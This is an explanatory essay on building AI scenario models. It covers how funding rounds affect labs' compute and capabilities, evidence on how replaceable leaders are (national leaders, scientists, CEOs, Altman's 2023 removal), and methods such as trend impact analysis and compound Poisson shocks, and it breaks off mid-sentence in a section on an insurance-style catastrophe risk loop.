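The analysis so far ignores competition from other buyers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. At a price 30% higher, a given sum rents 23% fewer chips.

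Under those conditions, one lab's new money mostly moves chips from one lab to another. In the clearest case, the Colossus deal, Anthropic gained 300,000 existing chips, xAI gave up about half of what it had at the end of 2025, and the world's total stayed the same. Over a longer period, the money does add to the total because higher prices lead chipmakers and builders to expand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The designer therefore also needs to set the fraction of a lab's new chips that add to the world's supply, which should start near zero and rise over the following years. The model should subtract the rest from other labs and cloud customers.

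OpenAI and Anthropic may still be able to use new funding to get many more chips that would otherwise go to others. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and kept growing by a third each year, it would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, few chips would be left to get from others, so new funding would have to pay for additional ones.

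Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that scarce computing power also became highly contentious in most games of Intelligence Rising, and that in about a third of the most recent games it was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced chips. The designers eventually added a mechanism for computing power because a participant asked for one. In a game without such a mechanism, a team that received sudden funding could buy chips without leaving fewer for the other teams.

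### What the chips buy

The last step, from chips to capability, is the weakest. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent capability growth. This is unusually direct evidence, since labs rarely publish such data. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

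That is small next to the money. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a fairly typical rate, would need about 70 million hours for 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had a million or more H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one model, they would finish in three days. At the two prices above, the run would cost between $120 million and $400 million, or at most about 1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. Most of the chips do other work, such as serving customers and running experiments, so doubling the company's budget doesn't automatically double the size of its models.

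Kaplan also compares models whose initial training was about equally good, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost level after that first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, had improved. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in the first stage but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. Two labs with the same budget could evidently get quite different results.

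Money is still important. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic, in an essay with two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, calls it the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic's very strongest models may also be exceptions. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that they may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress also needs money to work. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones.

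Money can also buy progress without buying chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by 3.7. Their runs were about ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. But a simulation that lets labs spend money only on chips will miss whatever they gain by paying for better data.

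A scenario designer still needs to estimate how much extra computing power speeds up AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one researcher's guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of that progress, which leaves at most 20% to 40% for computing power. Doubling Anthropic's computing budget equals six months of growth in that budget, so it would advance overall progress by perhaps five to ten weeks. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on having chips for experiments, the gain would be the full six months. This range is wide, but even six months is much less than the leap that "$119.5 billion" suggests.

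The gain from a very large funding round is probably a one-off. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that unusually large increases in training compute bring future capabilities forward, but that a lab can't keep increasing compute at that rate. In a simulation, a funding shock should therefore give a lab's capabilities a one-time boost. It should also raise their growth rate only if the designer has a further reason, such as extra experiments speeding up research.

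A funding round and faster AI progress can coincide without the funding having caused the progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The break in the fitted line falls in February 2026, the month in which OpenAI announced its $110 billion in funding. That coincidence is a poor basis for calibrating a scenario model, because the line uses the dates on which OpenAI released its models, and a model released in February was trained before the money could have bought any chips.

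### When the money stops

The same steps work for a sudden loss of funding, and OpenAI's difficulties in late 2026 are a mild example. On 2 November, Tangermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that the company was falling short of its fundraising goals. Four days later, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In early December OpenAI extended the round, which had a target of $20 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Pritchard (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*.

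If the missing $9 billion never arrives and OpenAI can't replace it from revenue or loans, the company would have $6.3 billion less for computing, assuming 70% of the money was meant for that. This is about 13% of its 2026 computing budget, which its president put at $50 billion. OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year, so the loss would set it back by about six weeks of growth. That would not amount to a collapse, and investors were still offering a much higher valuation than in February.

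A loss of funding doesn't move through the steps at the same speed as a gain. A lab keeps money it has already received if the investor later gets into trouble. FTX supplied most of Anthropic's 2022 round and went bankrupt that November, but Anthropic kept the money and the bankruptcy administrators sold FTX's shares. Commitments to suppliers are more dangerous, because a lab has to keep paying for chips it ordered in expectation of the next round, even if that round doesn't come. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much of this risk. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thought Amodei had misjudged by ordering too little. A model can allow for both mistakes by recording how much each lab has promised to spend as well as how much money it has.

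If only one lab runs short of money, its chips go to another company, as xAI's did (whatever xAI's reasons were). If investors abandon the whole industry, the world's stock of AI chips still grows, but more slowly. The stock has been roughly tripling every year, so it would still double in a year when purchases were halved.

Heavy tails can also make funding appear to collapse when it hasn't. AIAIAI.FYI's figures for private AI funding fall 58%, from $242 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $102 billion in the third. Without OpenAI's February round and Anthropic's May round, the totals for the three quarters are about $132 billion, $79 billion and $102 billion, which is a dip and a partial recovery. The designer should therefore test for a collapse using totals both with and without the largest deal, and apply the same margin in reverse, counting funding below a third of its trend as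 a collapse.

The record covers little except a boom, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of such a collapse. A designer would have to borrow a rate from another class of events, such as the crash in telecoms investment after 2000, and defend the comparison. Drawing each lab's loss independently would also be a mistake. Nvidia put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and Amazon and Google invest in labs that rent their computers. If the labs' customers stopped paying, these investors would lose income just when the labs most needed their money.

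## Estimating how much one person can change

A designer can count funding rounds, but nobody can measure how much one person changed, because that would require observing what would have happened with someone else in the same job. If OpenAI had had a different chief executive since 2019, investors might have given it just as much money, or they might have backed a rival. The important quantity for a scenario model is replaceability, meaning how far someone else in the same position would have done the same thing.

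### People or positions

A long tradition holds that individuals hardly matter. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) traces it to Tolstoy, who saw famous leaders as labels that people attach to events beyond anyone's control, and to Marx, who thought leaders could choose, but only among options already limited by history. The argument is strong when applied to AI. The head of an AI lab depends on investors who want growth and researchers who can leave, and knows that if the lab holds back a product, a competitor will probably release something similar. Anyone who ignores these pressures loses money, staff or the job, and someone more willing takes over. Individuals can therefore differ a great deal without changing much.

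The games of Intelligence Rising give this view some support. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. Many players knew about those concerns, yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team accept. Different people in the same role made the same choice. But they were playing under the same victory conditions, so they may only have been trying to win.

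Thomas Carlyle took the opposite view, that a few great individuals largely make history. The military historian John Keegan thought that the lives of just six men, including Lenin, Mao and Churchill, contain the twentieth century's political history. In a more careful version of this view, incentives settle most decisions, but the outcome depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge when incentives conflict or a crisis moves too fast for anyone to work them out. One such decision can matter more than years of routine ones if its consequences last.

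Max Weber, who stood between the two camps, thought individuals could matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy or custom did not constrain them. Researchers can test this idea by studying what happens when leaders die unexpectedly.

### When national leaders die

Jones and Olken studied leaders' effect on economic growth by looking only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since voters and coup plotters may remove leaders because the economy is doing badly. Among 1,108 national leaders between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death, and checked whether growth changed more than it usually did in those countries.

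The variance of the change in growth when successors took over was 31% higher than normal. Growth didn't rise or fall on average, because some successors did better and others worse.

Replaceability appears in their model as a single symbol. Let σ be the standard deviation of ordinary yearly swings in growth, T the number of years in each average, θ the extra growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's. The change in growth across a death then has a variance of

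2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

The first term represents luck and the second represents leadership. If successors are exact copies of their predecessors, ρ is 1 and the second term disappears, however much leaders matter. Jones and Olken set ρ to zero, which gives a θ of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. If successive leaders tend to be alike, θ must be larger to explain the same data. But the typical gap between a leader and the actual successor is about 2.1 points a year whatever the value of ρ, and this is the figure a scenario designer needs.

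For the 29 autocrats in the sample, the same gap is about 3 points. Jones and Olken found no effect for the 22 democratic leaders. The evidence of an effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached similar figures with a different method. They measured how well the leader's identity explains a country's yearly growth, then repeated the measurement a thousand times, each time shuffling the order in which each country's leaders had served. The real order explained growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to differences between leaders, again with little evidence of an effect in democracies. One explanation they offer is that democracies choose leaders of more even quality. If so, leadership could matter a lot in a democracy even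 though it made little difference which candidate won.

A designer can use this evidence to justify letting leaders vary, but has much less basis for deciding that a particular leader is better than average. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found few that were statistically significant.

In a model of a race between the United States and China, it would be a mistake to use the results to give the Chinese leader a wide range of possible effects and the American president almost none. The results concern a country's growth rate, which is very hard to move, so they can miss other kinds of influence. For example, a president can change the rules on chip exports in a day without any detectable effect on growth.

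### When leading scientists die

Similar studies show how replaceable researchers are. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) studied the unexpected deaths of 112 academic stars. After a star died, collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower.

The collaborators are only part of a field, however. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed whole subfields after the deaths of 452 leading life scientists and compared them with similar subfields whose stars had lived. The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The total did not fall, because everyone else had already been writing nearly nine-tenths of the papers. Much of the increase came from scientists who had worked in other fields. They drew on different earlier research,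 and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leading figure while that person was alive.

Other scientists therefore replaced the star's output but took the field in a new direction. In an AI scenario, losing a leading researcher should perhaps affect which methods people pursue more than how fast the field advances. Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, such as those where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few very large teams. Frontier AI is such a field, because the ordinary grant that lets an outsider with a good idea enter many areas of biology would not cover training a frontier model.

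### How much chief executives matter

Studies of chief executives are the closest to the case of an AI lab, and researchers disagree most about them. They usually take many companies' profits over many years and remove the variation explained by the year, the industry and the company. They then credit the chief executive with any remaining variation that coincides with a change in leadership. Their estimates of the chief executive's share are most often around 15% of the variation in performance.

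The main objection is that luck also differs from one chief executive to the next. If a company's yearly profit depended on the roll of a die and each chief executive served for three years, some would average five and others two, and the method would attribute the difference to them. In 2014 Markus Fitza tested how large this error could be by replacing real profits with random numbers. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports that the real data gave a chief-executive effect of 17.7% and the random numbers gave one of 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

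Quigley and Graffin think Fitza overcorrected. They used a method designed for data in which executives belong to companies and companies to industries. It gave an effect of about 22% with real profits and 0.1% with random ones. In *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza replied that the problem returns under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies.

Luck often comes in runs. A company with a popular product, for example, may do well for several years under almost anyone. A test of leaders' influence has to allow for such runs, and Berry and Fowler's does so by shuffling each leader's whole period in office as one block. They found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, but clear effects for sports coaches, so the test can detect leaders' influence in at least some settings.

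A designer could reasonably start by assuming that the ordinary head of a large company accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance, then try zero and 20%. Even that range may not cover exceptional leaders. Both Fitza and his critics dropped any company that had only one chief executive throughout the study period, because they could not separate that person's effect from the company's. Quigley and Graffin's data run from 1993 to 2012, so the rule excludes a company like Amazon, which Jeff Bezos ran until 2021.

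### Leaders who skipped the usual selection

Gautam Mukunda's *Indispensable* (2012) offers a way to guess which leaders would be hard to replace. Most large organisations test candidates for years before giving one of them power. The candidates who remain tend to resemble each other, so it matters little which of them gets the job, even if they are all excellent. Mukunda calls leaders chosen this way "filtered". An "unfiltered" leader arrived by another route, such as founding the organisation or winning an unexpected election, and is more likely to do something that no other candidate would have done.

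Mukunda found that American presidents with little previous experience of high office were more likely to be near the top or the bottom of historians' rankings. Abraham Lincoln is his best-known example of a success among these "unfiltered" presidents. But there have been fewer than fifty presidents, and historians may give extreme rankings to those with dramatic stories. Jones and Olken's data loosely fit the idea. Leaders who had seized power seemed to have somewhat stronger effects than other autocrats, but with only 13 leaders in each group, the result was far from conclusive.

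Founders, who are almost by definition unfiltered, run several of the leading AI labs. Satya Nadella spent 22 years at Microsoft before becoming chief executive, whereas Sam Altman and Dario Amodei helped found the companies they now lead. When a founder leaves, the board usually chooses the successor from a list of experienced candidates. The first handover at an AI lab may therefore change more than any later one.

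### Judging a single decision

Averages across dozens of leaders are little help in estimating the effect of one decision in one week. A designer can instead name the decision, ask who else could have made it, judge what they would probably have done, and estimate how long the difference would have lasted. The answers will be guesses, but other people can challenge each one separately.

Stanislav Petrov is a good first case. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers indicated that five American missiles were approaching. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything and decided only what to report. Another officer could easily have been on duty that night, and Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have passed on the warning. Even if one had, to retaliate Soviet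 leaders would have had to believe that the United States had started a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar would soon have shown no missiles.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if a substitute had a 50% chance of reporting an attack, and such a report had a 10% chance of leading to war, then Petrov's presence that night reduced the chance of war by five percentage points. That is much less than "the man who saved the world" implies, but it is still an enormous effect for one report, because the damage from a war would have lasted for generations.

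Vasili Arkhipov's influence came from an accident of position. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By the usual account, its exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. On the other submarines in the group, a captain needed only the political officer's agreement. Arkhipov, the group's chief of staff, happened to be aboard B-59, so the captain needed his consent too, and Arkhipov talked him out of it. Without Arkhipov, there would have been no third person to object. (Accounts of what happened on board differ, and the best-known one comes from a single member of the crew.)

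Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare these decisions with the dice rolls in their game and worry that the next roll may go worse. Dice are a sensible way to represent such moments, but a designer should be careful about how often to roll them. People remember Petrov and Arkhipov because their decisions came at unusually dangerous moments, and forget the thousands of officers whose judgement made no difference.

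### Altman's removal and return

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 may seem to show that Altman was irreplaceable. On Friday 17 November the board removed him as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next few days, the board appointed two interim chief executives, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. By the following Wednesday, Altman was set to return.

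The influence of individual directors on Sam Altman's removal should be estimated separately from their influence on his return. OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so any one of the other four could have stopped the removal by voting against it. One of those four, Ilya Sutskever, publicly regretted taking part within three days. Three other directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, and the attempt might well have failed with nine people on the board. Each director had a great deal of influence largely because the board was so small.

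Hundreds of employees and a very large investor demanded Altman's return, and his return did not depend on any one of them. Many employees admired him, but they also had money at stake, because a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. They might have defended another successful chief executive in much the same way.

Altman was away for only five days, so nobody learned what OpenAI would have done without him. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, had suggested two months earlier that AI development should slow from a speed of ten to a one or two. If Shear had kept the job, most of the staff could still have carried on the same work at Microsoft under Altman. A scenario designer who replaces Altman with someone more cautious also has to decide whether the researchers and computing power stay.

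The effect on the board probably lasted longest. Directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted against Altman, left under the settlement. Sutskever lost his seat and left the company six months later. Later directors had good reason to doubt they could dismiss their chief executive. Altman's absence would probably have changed OpenAI's share of investment more than the total, since investors have backed Anthropic heavily without him.

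### Amodei's call for a slowdown

It is hard to know whether someone else would have called for a slowdown if Amodei had not done so in September 2026. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The idea was already popular, then, among people the labs need. Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call.

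Those three were also the most obvious people to have made the call if Amodei hadn't. What happened fits two explanations. One of the three might have made the call within a few months anyway, in which case Amodei changed little except the date. Or they might all have been willing to follow but not to go first, in which case there might have been no call at all without him.

Past events offer a little evidence of how much one person matters. In March 2023 another open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Altman and Amodei did not. Heading a lab was evidently not enough to make someone call for a slowdown, and something had changed by 2026, whether the technology, the mood among employees or Amodei's own opinion. If Amodei had not been Anthropic's chief executive, the job would probably have gone to another of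 the founders, who had left OpenAI together partly over safety. That person might well have made the same call. Removing Amodei from a scenario may therefore change much less than removing Anthropic.

How long a call to slow down makes a difference depends on whether anyone slows down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". If Congress passes nothing and the labs carry on as before, the call will have changed little, whoever made it. A designer should treat the call and the slowdown as separate events. It would also make sense to run the scenario with the call in September 2026, with it six months later, and without it.

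### Ways to represent a person

A designer who decides that a person matters can model that person's influence in several ways, each with a different assumption about how easily the person could be replaced.

| Method | How it works | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Role with varying traits | The head of a lab is more or less cautious in different runs | The designer knows roughly how much possible leaders differ |
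| Succession event | A leader departs and someone else takes over | The successor is different enough to matter |
| Veto at one decision | One person can stop a particular action | Nobody else would have stopped it |
| Named character | A real person acts as their past behaviour suggests | That person keeps the position and remains consistent |

The best default is to model a role whose holder's traits can vary, because the leadership studies give much better evidence that leaders vary than that any particular leader is unusual. The range of traits should be narrow where years of selection have made the candidates alike, and wider for founders.

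Researchers have counted how often leaders are replaced. In Berry and Fowler's data, about 11% of companies changed their chief executive in an average year, compared with 27% of democracies and 5.5% of autocracies that changed their national leader. At 11% a year, the chance that at least one of five AI labs changes its chief executive within three years is about 83%, if departures are independent. Founders may stay longer, but a scenario in which every chief executive stays for several years still needs a reason. The effect of each change is much harder to estimate. Many handovers will make almost no difference to a lab's direction, although they can disrupt its work for a while. Jones and Olken excluded the year of each leader's death to avoid measuring such disruption, but a scenario designer may want to include it, since OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff in five days.

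A veto suits cases like Petrov's, or a lab's decision to release a model that has failed a safety test. The risk is leaving out other people who could have stopped the same action. If one person has a 50% chance of blocking a release, the release goes ahead half the time. If three people each independently have a 50% chance of blocking it, it goes ahead only one time in eight. A model that includes just one of the three greatly overstates that person's influence.

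Naming a real person can be justified when the power belongs to the person rather than the job. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors cannot dismiss him as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and a new chief executive would not automatically inherit those votes. Even then, it may be enough to describe him in the model as "a founder with a majority of the votes".

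Naming a real person in a scenario can mislead readers if they mistake a guess about that person's character for knowledge. Sutskever voted to remove Altman and, three days later, signed the letter demanding his return. Few people would have predicted both from his public statements. A named role can also go out of date. A scenario written in October 2023 that gave Sutskever a leading part at OpenAI in 2025 would have been wrong by May 2024. Readers may also judge a scenario by whether they like the famous person at its center.

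An easy check is to replace the person's name with a job title and reread the scenario. If the events still make sense, they don't depend on who holds the job. Otherwise, the designer should write down which fact about the person the events depend on, such as a large shareholding or an old quarrel, and then see what happens when that fact changes.

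## Putting shocks into quantitative models

Once a designer has estimated a rate and a size for each shock, even roughly, a quantitative model needs a way to combine them with its baseline. Trend impact analysis, which Ted Gordon invented at the consultancy The Futures Group in the 1970s, is one way to do this. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* calls it a hybrid method because it combines a trend drawn from past data with events supplied by experts.

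### Trend impact analysis

*Applied Futurism*, a study note from the Society of Actuaries, sets out the steps for adding shocks to a model. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to past data and extends it to get a baseline. In an AI scenario model, the curve might show one lab's computing power.

A panel of experts then lists plausible events that would each push the variable well away from the curve. It should be possible to verify afterwards whether each event happened. "Investors lose faith in AI" can't be verified until somebody defines it, for example as private funding falling below a third of its trend.

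For each event, the experts estimate how likely it is to have happened by several dates, and describe its effect with five numbers. Three are the times from the event until the effect first appears, is largest and settles. The other two are the sizes of the largest effect and the settled one. In the note's example, an event has a 15% chance of happening by 2000, 25% by 2010 and 50% by 2020. Its effect begins after two years, peaks at 15% above the trend after five, and settles at 5% below the trend after ten.

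A single figure for the shock's size would not have shown that reversal. A ban on chip exports could have the opposite pattern, sharply reducing the banned country's computing power at first, then reducing it less, or even increasing it, once the country has built its own chip factories.

A simulation that runs in one-year steps needs yearly probabilities. If the event in the example hasn't happened by 2000, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 1.2% a year until 2010 and 4% a year from 2010 to 2020.

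The quickest way to include the events is to multiply each one's probability by its effect and add the results to the baseline curve. The resulting average is correct, but it may not match any possible future. For example, a 10% chance that a lab triples its computing power raises the average by 20%. The lab will end up with either three times as much or no change, so a plan for 20% more would suit neither case.

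It is therefore better to simulate many separate futures, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In each simulated year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every event that hasn't yet happened. If the number is below the event's probability for that year, the event happens and its effect begins. The computer repeats the whole period thousands of times, and the designer looks at the spread of results. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of 26% is usually within one percentage point of what a million runs would give, but adding runs doesn't correct errors in the input probabilities.

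Actuaries still use trend impact analysis. SOA's *Back to the Futurism* describes a 2020 study that combined it with Monte Carlo simulation to project US inflation, Treasury yields, share returns and corporate bond yields up to ten years ahead. But *Applied Futurism* concedes that the list of events is certain to be incomplete, and that even with a complete list, the probabilities and timings would be hard to get right. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, says that some quantitative methods are "simply putting a number on expert judgment". Trend impact analysis at least records the numbers, so other people can change them and rerun the model.

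### Events that change each other's chances

The simplest version of trend impact analysis treats every event as independent. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon and Olaf Helmer had already developed an alternative, cross-impact analysis, in 1966. They wanted to find out whether forecasts could account for how future events may interact. Experts fill in a table showing how the probability of each event changes if another one happens. Whenever an event occurs in a run, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the others.

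The table also exposes estimates that contradict each other. Suppose an expert gives a trailing lab a 25% chance of a very large funding round, and thinks a rival government will subsidise its own lab with a probability of 60% if the round happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a subsidy must then be

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% = 22.5%

If the same expert has separately put the probability of the subsidy at 40%, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Experts often give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. *The Current state of scenario development* describes a program by the French futurist Michel Godet that corrects experts' figures to fit the laws of probability. The corrected figures are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

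### Shocks that can happen more than once

An event on a list usually happens once or not at all, but very large funding rounds recur. A jump process, in which a quantity changes suddenly at unpredictable times, can represent them. The standard version is the compound Poisson process, which insurers use for claims:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here t is the number of years since the start, and N(t) is the number of shocks that have happened by time t. Z₁ is the size of the first shock, Z₂ the size of the second, and so on. X(t) is the total effect of these shocks, which is zero if none has happened.

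The number of shocks is random. If they arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and one shock makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of exactly n shocks by time t is

P(N(t) = n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is n multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. The sizes are random too, which is why the process is called compound. In the basic version, they all come from one distribution and don't depend on how many shocks there are. The average total effect is then λt multiplied by the average size.

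The formula adds shocks together, which suits insurance claims but not a shock that triples a lab's computing power. The usual solution is to let each Z be the natural logarithm of the multiplier. A tripling then adds about 1.1 to X(t), and two triplings add about 2.2. The lab's computing power at time t is its baseline multiplied by e^X(t).

### An illustrative race between two labs

In an example with invented figures, a trailing lab's computing power triples every year for four years, so without shocks it grows 81-fold. Funding shocks arrive at an average rate of 0.25 a year, or one over the four years, and each one adds a further tripling.

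| Shocks in four years | Chance | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 81-fold |
| One | 37% | 243-fold |
| Two | 18% | 729-fold |
| Three | 6% | 2,187-fold |
| Four or more | 2% | At least 6,561-fold |

The median run has one shock and 243-fold growth. Mean growth is about 599-fold, more than the lab achieves in nearly three-quarters of the runs. The 8% of runs with three or more shocks account for 58% of the mean, so a designer who reports only the mean is mostly describing those rare runs.

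If the rate is half as high, 61% of runs have no shock. The median falls to the baseline of 81-fold and the mean to about 220-fold. The median can also be misleading. Because every shock in the example has the same size, it stays at 81-fold for any rate up to about 0.17 a year and then jumps to 243-fold. Two designers with almost identical models, one using a rate of 0.17 and the other 0.18, would report medians that differ by a factor of three, so it is safer to publish the whole table.

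The model can also include a leading lab that starts with five times as much computing power, grows equally fast and has no shocks. One tripling would leave the trailing lab behind, but two would multiply its computing power by nine and put it in front. The chance of at least two shocks in four years is 26% at the higher rate and 9% at the lower. Halving the rate cuts the chance of overtaking by almost two-thirds because the trailing lab needs two rare events. At the higher rate, the chance is only about 3% after one year and 9% after two, so a two-year study would make the leader look much safer than a four-year study would.

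Both rates are probably too high for a real trailing lab. The funding record gave a rate of about 0.3 a year for all labs combined, and both clear shocks in it went to OpenAI.

The baseline may also be too high, because past growth can already include shocks. Suppose the yearly tripling came from steady growth plus an average of 0.25 shocks a year. Without the shocks, the lab would have grown about 2.3-fold a year, or 27-fold in four years. The median run, which has one shock, then grows 81-fold, matching the original trend.

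Giving every shock the same size can understate the chance of overtaking the leader. If half the shocks multiply computing power by 1.5 and half by 6, one of each still multiplies it by nine, as two triplings do, but a single large shock is now enough to overtake the leader. The chance of overtaking rises from 26% to 39%, although shocks are no more frequent.

If the multipliers follow a power law with an α of 1, one of the values considered for funding rounds, mean growth is infinite. A simulation would still give a finite mean, but it would tend to rise as the designer added runs. The median, the chance of overtaking, and a mean calculated with a stated ceiling on shock size would all remain meaningful.

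### When shocks cluster or rivals respond

The basic process also assumes that shocks are independent of each other and that nobody reacts to them. Neither assumption is realistic for funding, since one investor's bet can persuade others to invest, and a leader is likely to respond when a rival is catching up. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other invented figures.

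| Assumption | Trailing lab ahead after four years, 0.25 shocks a year | Same, 0.125 shocks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, no response | 26% | 9% |
| Shocks always arrive in pairs | 39% | 22% |
| Leader has its own shocks at the same rate | 13% | 6% |
| Leader doubles its computing power after each shock | 2% | 0.2% |
| All the extra chips come from the leader | 63% (level or ahead) | 39% (level or ahead) |

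If shocks arrive in pairs but their average number stays the same, more runs have none. At the higher rate, the share of runs without a shock rises from 37% to 61%, and median growth falls to 81-fold. Mean growth rises to about 4,400-fold because every run with a shock has at least two. Pairing helps the trailing lab only because the lab needs two shocks to overtake. If one were enough, pairing would lower its chance of overtaking from 63% to 39%.

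The effect of the leader's response depends on where the chips come from. For example, a leader might have 50 units of computing power and a trailing lab 10, with each shock tripling the trailing lab's total. If the leader can buy more chips and doubles its own total after every shock, the trailing lab needs four shocks to get ahead. If chips are so scarce that every extra one comes from the leader, the first shock takes 20 units from the leader and leaves both labs with 30. Real cases should fall between these extremes.

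A general investment boom might not change which lab leads. If every shock triples both labs' computing power, a leader with five times its rival's computing power keeps that ratio, although both labs reach any given level sooner. Simulating each lab's funding separately would miss this shared effect.

Halving the rate changes the first result by a factor of about three, but changing the assumptions about rivals moves it from 2% to 63%. A designer with limited time should probably spend more of it modeling how rivals respond than refining the rate.

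### Scenario writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the rates and sizes of unprecedented catastrophic harms from advanced AI. Risk analysis normally starts from a list of things that can go wrong, but for AI much of that list is missing. The paper also warns of what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

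Their model is an exercise from American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury gives insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. The insurers estimate the damage to property, the cost to businesses that have to close and the medical claims of injured workers.

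Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into three classes: those people have observed, those they have imagined but that haven't yet happened, and those nobody has thought of. They call the last class *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". In their model, nobody forgets anything, so events can move only from unimagined to imagined to observed.

The process starts with an agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writing a detailed story of one catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who are experienced in pricing risks, estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates as real events happen. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of total risk and publishes it with the story. It then writes another story, and continues for as long as the next round seems worth more than it costs.

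A useful story contains at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the paper's main AI example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The authorities could step in when the terrorist questions the AI system or looks for a laboratory, or they could warn passengers. The loop can therefore suggest precautions even if the underwriters' figures are poor.

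The mathematics is a compound Poisson process with ordinary variation added. For each type of catastrophe k, the running total at time t is

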